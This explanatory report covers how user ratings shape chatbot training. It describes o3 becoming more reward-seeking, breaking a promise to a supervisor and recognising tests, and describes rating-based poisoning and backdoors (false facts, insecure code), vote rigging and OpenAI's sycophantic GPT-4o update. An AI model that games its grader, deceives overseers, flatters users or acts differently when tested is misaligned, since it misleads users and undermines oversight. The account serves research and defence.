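Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a much stronger model, OpenAI's o3. They asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even when its users or developers want something else. The grader here is an automated process that scores answers during training.

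A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave the same way when users and the grader want the same thing, so the researchers created conflicts between the two. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that stated the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is serving the grader over its users.

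They applied this method to four versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership and involved no grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

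| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty would score well, and far less honest otherwise. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

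These results concern an automated grader and mostly programming tasks, so they don't show that training on thumbs ratings would have the same effect. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the developer or the user. It identified the first two correctly, but on three of four tests it found that the user-pleasing model, the most relevant one for user feedback, leaned slightly towards the grader. They think they had trained that model less thoroughly than the others.

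The findings do suggest that a stronger manipulative model could pass a safety test by recognising it, whereas the chatbot that targeted 2% of users passed because the tests did not include the cues that triggered its manipulation. In some of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues published, models noticed that the researchers had put the users in conflict with the grader, and sided with the users because they expected the test to reward that choice.

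## Attacks by users who rate in bad faith

The simulated users in the previous section rewarded harmful answers because they liked them. Real users can also give false ratings to change the model for everyone else. Researchers call this poisoning, which means supplying training data to make a model behave badly.

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can edit the training set and so can write both the questions and the answers. Users of a chat assistant have less control, because they write the prompt but can only mark the model's answer good or bad. A prompt can still lead the model to state a claim that it would never make otherwise, and training on a thumbs-up makes the claim more probable after that prompt. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the claim may also become more probable when other people ask ordinary questions about the subject.

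### An animal that doesn't exist

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this spillover is large enough to matter by trying to make a model treat two invented animals as real. They used KTO to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr's makers had already used, so those answers should have changed the model little. The other 200 were poisoned, but an ordinary user could have obtained and rated all of them in a chat window.

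The test paired each invented statement with a normal one and recorded which one the model gave a higher probability. Before training, Zephyr gave the invented statement the higher probability 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time with one version of the attack and 65% with another. When the researchers put the poisoned answers directly into the training set, the figure was 97%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 63% before training to around 60% after.

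A model picking at random would favour the invented statement half the time. The 51% result therefore means training removed Zephyr's preference for the normal statement, and the 65% result shows a modest preference for the invented one.

Hilel and colleagues also used false financial news, such as a report of a sudden 9% fall in the American stock market. Adding 1,000 poisoned ratings to a training set of 2,000 ordinary ones raised the model's preference for the false headlines from 27% to 85%.

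### Open questions and other training methods

People seldom ask an assistant to choose between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the model mostly answered from what it had learned before the attack. The invented facts appeared in 16% of answers when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, and few attackers could poison half of the training data.

For the open questions, the researchers also had to cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value to keep the model from collapsing during training. The evidence that the attack left general ability intact comes from a multiple-choice test, which might not reveal damage to the model's writing.

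The attack was much weaker under DPO. The model favoured the invented statements in 11% of multiple-choice questions and repeated them in 5% of open-ended answers. The abstract of the revised *LLM Hypnosis* describes the effects as persisting under both methods, which somewhat overstates a rise from 5% to 11%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar weakness when 10% of the training pairs were poisoned. After DPO, the models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they wrote to new prompts. DPO can widen the gap in probability between two answers without making either one likely.

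Insecure code was the exception. Hilel and colleagues rewarded programs that switched off the check that a website is genuine, which would let someone intercept the data sent to it. After the attack, 60% of the model's open-ended answers contained the flaw. In an earlier version of the experiment, where 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model preferred the insecure code 53% of the time, up from at most 3%. Code is probably an easier target than an invented animal because the model can already write both the safe and the unsafe version, so training only has to change how often it produces each.

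These results all come from small models. The researchers repeated some tests on Qwen 2.5-7B, but models of this size hallucinate often. Even without poisoning, Zephyr preferred the false headlines about a third of the time.

### The number of poisoned ratings and their share

Honest users may not outweigh a few hundred hostile ones, even when a company has millions of ratings. In the test with false news, adding honest ratings had only a limited effect. With 1,000 poisoned examples, raising the number of ordinary ones from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the poisoned share from 33% to 9%, but the model still favoured the false headlines 73% of the time, down from 85%.

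Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and found that 100 poisoned documents were too few but 250 were enough to make the models write gibberish after the trigger. This held even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

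A larger dataset means more training updates, but the model still trains on every poisoned example. Clean data can dilute the poison only if it covers the same subject. An honest rating of a recipe or a spreadsheet formula does almost nothing to reverse an update about an imaginary animal. If the rail company receives 5,000 honest ratings about refunds, 250 hostile ones on that subject are a small minority, but if it receives only ten honest ratings about a rare type of ticket, 250 hostile ones would dominate what the model learns about that ticket.

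Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 isn't an estimate of how many thumbs-ups an attack would need. They studied backdoors, which are an extreme case because clean data almost never contain the trigger. They also assumed an attacker who could write the training examples, and they found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

Other results seem to suggest that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, edited 3% of a set of preference pairs so that a trigger would make models mention a chosen company or political topic. Across 22 models, the increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 to about 82 percentage points, and larger models weren't reliably safer. The effect grew steadily with the logarithm of the poisoned share. But the researchers altered part of an existing dataset, so a larger share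 also meant more poisoned examples, and either could explain the effect.

Theory also leaves open how much data an attack requires. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading a model by adding preference data may take many poisoned examples, but it also cites a method that succeeds by reversing a few carefully chosen labels.

### Scoring each user's reliability

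Someone who gives one false rating will probably give more, so a developer can judge ratings by who gave them. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of doing this. The task was to train a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages from 200 examples, labelled by users who contributed about ten each. Half the users were honest and half were simulated trolls.

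The best method divides the examples into groups and predicts the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups. It then discards everything from users who disagree with the predictions too often, along with any remaining labels that disagree. The table shows the final classifier's error rate for two kinds of troll. The error rate was 4% with only honest users.

| Defence | Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Trolls who submit only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe |
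|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two kinds of removal eliminated most of the avoidable damage from ordinary trolls. It found 83% of the bad examples, but nearly half of the examples it removed were good. All three methods did worse than no defence against the trolls in the last column. Ju and colleagues think this is partly because the data held no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A false claim about an obscure subject poses the same problem because no honest user has rated an answer about that subject.

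The benefit may also be smaller on ratings from real users, most of whom are honest. When Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, discarding the ratings of unreliable BlenderBot 3 users improved it only slightly.

The corrected training losses described earlier can't replace judging users, because most of them assume errors are random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* identifies deliberate label flips in a fixed dataset as a research gap and proposes versions of DPO to fill it.

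### Limits on each account

A developer can cap the number of ratings it accepts from each account or give later ones less weight. If an account's second rating counts as half a rating, its third as a third and so on, 100 ratings from that account count as about five.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) provides a way to estimate what such limits cost an attacker. It concerns Chatbot Arena, where votes determine public rankings rather than training data. If an attack takes N actions and each account may perform m, the total cost is

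(N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × cost of an action + fixed cost

Without defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it to build software that recognises which anonymous model wrote an answer. In a simulation, moving the top model down one place took 557 votes, but casting them took 35,000 interactions because that model seldom came up. With a limit of five actions per account, that would require 7,000 accounts.

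Limits protect a log of thumbs ratings less well. The attacker already knows which model is answering, and every conversation can produce a useful rating. If 250 ratings were enough, the same limit would require only 50 accounts. Bursztein (2018), a Google anti-abuse specialist, adds in the survey *Attacks against machine learning* that limits across the industry have helped create a black market in accounts. Requiring a phone number or a CAPTCHA raises the price of accounts but also discourages honest users.

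Statistical checks for suspicious voting have had mixed results. In the leaderboard study, a test comparing each user's votes with normal voting patterns caught careless attackers but missed those who voted in line with the public rankings whenever their target model wasn't in the contest. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred votes could be enough to raise a model's ranking if the attacker also voted strategically in contests between other models. Filtering the votes reduced the effect, but the favoured model still gained more than six places.

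### Checking the prompts and the answers

To poison the ratings, an attacker has to use prompts that draw out the false claim, and those prompts often look unlike ordinary questions. A developer can discard ratings when the prompt dictates what the answer should say, which should remove the crudest attacks. The filter would also discard some useful ratings, because honest users dictate wording when they ask for a translation or a piece of fiction. Chatbot Arena already discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name, but according to the leaderboard study, a user could get round this by asking for the name in code.

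Trusted raters would easily recognise an imaginary animal, though they can miss subtler errors, as honest users do. Choosing which ratings they should check is harder. If 250 of a company's 100,000 ratings are hostile, a random sample of 300 has a 47% chance of containing no hostile ratings. The company would do better to check a few ratings from each account that rates heavily and from any subject that suddenly attracts many ratings.

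The choice of training method may help too. KTO reinforces the stored answers, including any that an attacker prompted. If the company instead uses a reward model to score new answers to other prompts, and none of them mentions the invented animal, training has no false claim to reinforce. Using a reward model this way wouldn't protect against insecure code, because models sometimes write it without encouragement. With prompt optimisation, staff could find a false claim by reading the new instructions.

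Before releasing a retrained model, the developer can run it and the old one on the same requests and examine where their answers differ. Bursztein recommends this, along with a fixed set of trusted examples that every new version must handle correctly. General ability tests aren't enough, since the poisoned models in *LLM Hypnosis* scored about the same on them as before. The comparison should include ordinary questions about every subject in the new ratings. An attack meant to mislead ordinary users has to affect the answers to such questions, which makes it easier to find than a backdoor with a secret trigger.

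### Attacks on real systems

Attackers have abused feedback buttons on other kinds of systems. Bursztein describes at least four large attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". In 2017, a group from the website 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores.

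As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of someone using ratings to plant a false claim or a security flaw in a commercial language model. The developers of Chatbot Arena also knew of no attempts to rig their rankings when the leaderboard study appeared in January 2025. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one could look like an ordinary hallucination or careless code. Hilel and colleagues contacted the major model providers about the weakness, and they acknowledge that the providers' unpublished filters may already prevent such attacks.

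## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a commercial chatbot trained on thumbs ratings occurred in April 2025, without any attackers. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' ratings and decided to release it partly because of positive ratings.

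### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company announced better use of memory, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. It didn't mention a new use of ratings.

Complaints started at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes users whom the chatbot called geniuses. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions a more worrying case, an experiment in which the chatbot applauded acute psychotic episodes. OpenAI said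 that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's two posts about the incident give no figure for how common such answers were.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

### A new reward among several changes

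In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second post, on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that users' preference for agreeable answers had probably amplified the effect.

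Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer about the cereal cafe 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. A third reward, for something unrelated, such as using recent information, scores them equally. Training uses a weighted average of the three.

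| Weight on main reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Weight on third reward | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

If a team tested either new reward separately, the candid answer would still score higher. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the third reward does not favor flattery. Removing either new reward would fix the problem, so calling the thumbs reward the only cause would be misleading. The real update was more complicated, because memory and fresher data may have affected the model without adding a reward. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

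Because the update made several changes at once, OpenAI's explanation that the thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy is a hypothesis. To measure that contribution, OpenAI would have to train versions that differed only in the thumbs reward and test each for sycophancy. The company reported no such comparison and called its explanation an "early assessment". Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that teams examined the parts of the update and found the cause, which was that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their article contains no measurement to support this either.

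Other evidence makes it likely that ratings contributed to the flattery. Meta's trial with hearts changed only the weight on users' approval, and the assistant became more cheerful and less helpful. People voting on answers to their own questions have also shown a preference for agreement. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot that way. The company kept the March version because going back further would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding. If OpenAI added the thumbs reward only in April, as its second post implies, that reward can't explain the flattery in March.

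Ratings may have influenced training before April. In its first post, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as part of how it teaches its models, without limiting this to the latest update. In a release note from August 2024, it also mentioned experiments with new research methods "based on user feedback". The accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used feedback in another way, such as choosing training examples, and introduced a separate reward for it in April.

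### Why the checks didn't stop it

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality. The results of these tests, which it calls offline evaluations, generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and researchers there were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users. Users who want praise for a bad plan aren't malicious, so those tests were unlikely to catch sycophancy.

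The A/B test was positive too. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to a handful, and that users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Only the staff who tried the model by hand, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", had doubts. Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, the company overruled a specific warning about it.

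OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was weak evidence against sycophancy because it counted thumbs ratings, which the model had been trained to improve. Suppose flattery raises the share of answers that get a thumbs-up from 80% to 85%, whether or not the advice is sound. The reward will favour flattery, training will produce more of it, and the A/B test will show an improvement of up to five points. The company will then have two favourable results that both come from the same bias.

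The other measures in the test, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, don't fully solve this because they also depend on what users enjoy. An independent check would have to measure something else, such as whether a business adviser would endorse the answer.

The public complaints and the A/B test can both be accurate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update, but vocal users, like people who click a thumb, are not a random sample. A person who receives one flattering reply may also find it reasonable, while people comparing screenshots online can see that the chatbot is praising everyone. The complaints revealed a real fault but did not show that the average user disliked the model.

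### Whether to stop using ratings or use them better

Some outsiders concluded that companies should keep such data out of training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a model that cheats on a measure of users' approval learns to manipulate the users, whereas one that cheats on a maths test produces answers that pass the test but are wrong. The experiments with simulated users support Shear's concern, although they used a much smaller model and made approval the main reward.

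Others put more of the blame on testing. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin". After the second, he was surprised that the company seemed to have only just begun using its thumbs data this way, but he thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, pointed to the lack of sycophancy tests and hoped the company would now test for every goal in its published rules. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the behaviour to both lapses in quality control and overtraining on thumbs ratings.

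OpenAI admits that it had no launch test for sycophancy and that it released the update despite its testers' doubts. The role of ratings in training is an inference, so the criticism of the release process has firmer support. However, a better test would only have blocked this version and would not have removed any reward that favoured agreeable answers.

Giving up ratings also has a drawback. OpenAI defended them as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Training only on thumbs-downs could still encourage flattery, since users can mark down honest criticism as well as mistakes. Removing ratings from training but still relying on them in A/B tests would not be enough either, because a company that repeatedly releases whichever candidate users like best also selects for flattery, though more slowly.

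### What OpenAI promised and did

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its launch process and have volunteers test some models before release. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. It considered this more effective than changing the system prompt, which is easier but has less influence on what a model writes.

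| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | Change in sycophancy among real users |
|---|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 | n/a |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 | −69% (free), −75% (paid) |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | n/a |

The comparison is with the GPT-4o in use at the time, not the version withdrawn in April, so plenty of sycophancy remained after the rollback. The fall is large, but training had rewarded low sycophancy scores, and a model can learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scoring system detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. The measurement on real traffic makes it less likely that the gain was limited to the test prompts, but it doesn't rule out subtler flattery.

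Some users found the less flattering GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI was thus checking personality changes for sycophancy, as it had promised, but it was also responding to the same kind of demand that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

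OpenAI had meanwhile become concerned about users in distress as well as flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The April update can't account for all of these cases, because it was live for only a few days and the troubling conversations continued through the spring and summer. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. It also began testing whether its models encouraged emotional reliance.

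OpenAI was evidently still tracking sycophancy in May 2026, when one of its research leads said that a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant was less sycophantic, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, has no separate section on sycophancy, though it covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. In the accompanying announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company said the model would offer a correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful, but gave no measurement.

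The August report also shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting results. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's rules, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because online tests with real users had found no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave favourable online tests more weight than a warning from another source. But these tests checked for harmful answers instead of measuring whether users liked the responses, so they are much better evidence of safety.

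### Does OpenAI still train on thumbs ratings?

OpenAI has not said publicly whether thumbs ratings still contribute a reward in training. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, says the company has "changed how we use feedback" and is working on measuring long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer at the time. It does not explain what changed.

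In the same post, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people got what they came for, but still tracked how often they returned. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o had done well on daily return visits, so this measure wouldn't have prevented its release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

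Users' preferences still influenced some of OpenAI's training after the incident. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that selects the model to answer each request. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included measured correctness and how often users preferred particular responses. In March 2026 the company said that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That could mean that OpenAI used a reward based on ratings, or only that staff read complaints and changed the training.

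A newer use of feedback carries less risk of rewarding flattery. For its August 2026 models, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models and turned them into test questions. Another model with web access then checked the new answers for mistakes, so users' feedback affected the choice of questions but not the grading.

OpenAI's help pages still allow it to train on rated conversations, but they don't explain whether or how it uses the ratings themselves.
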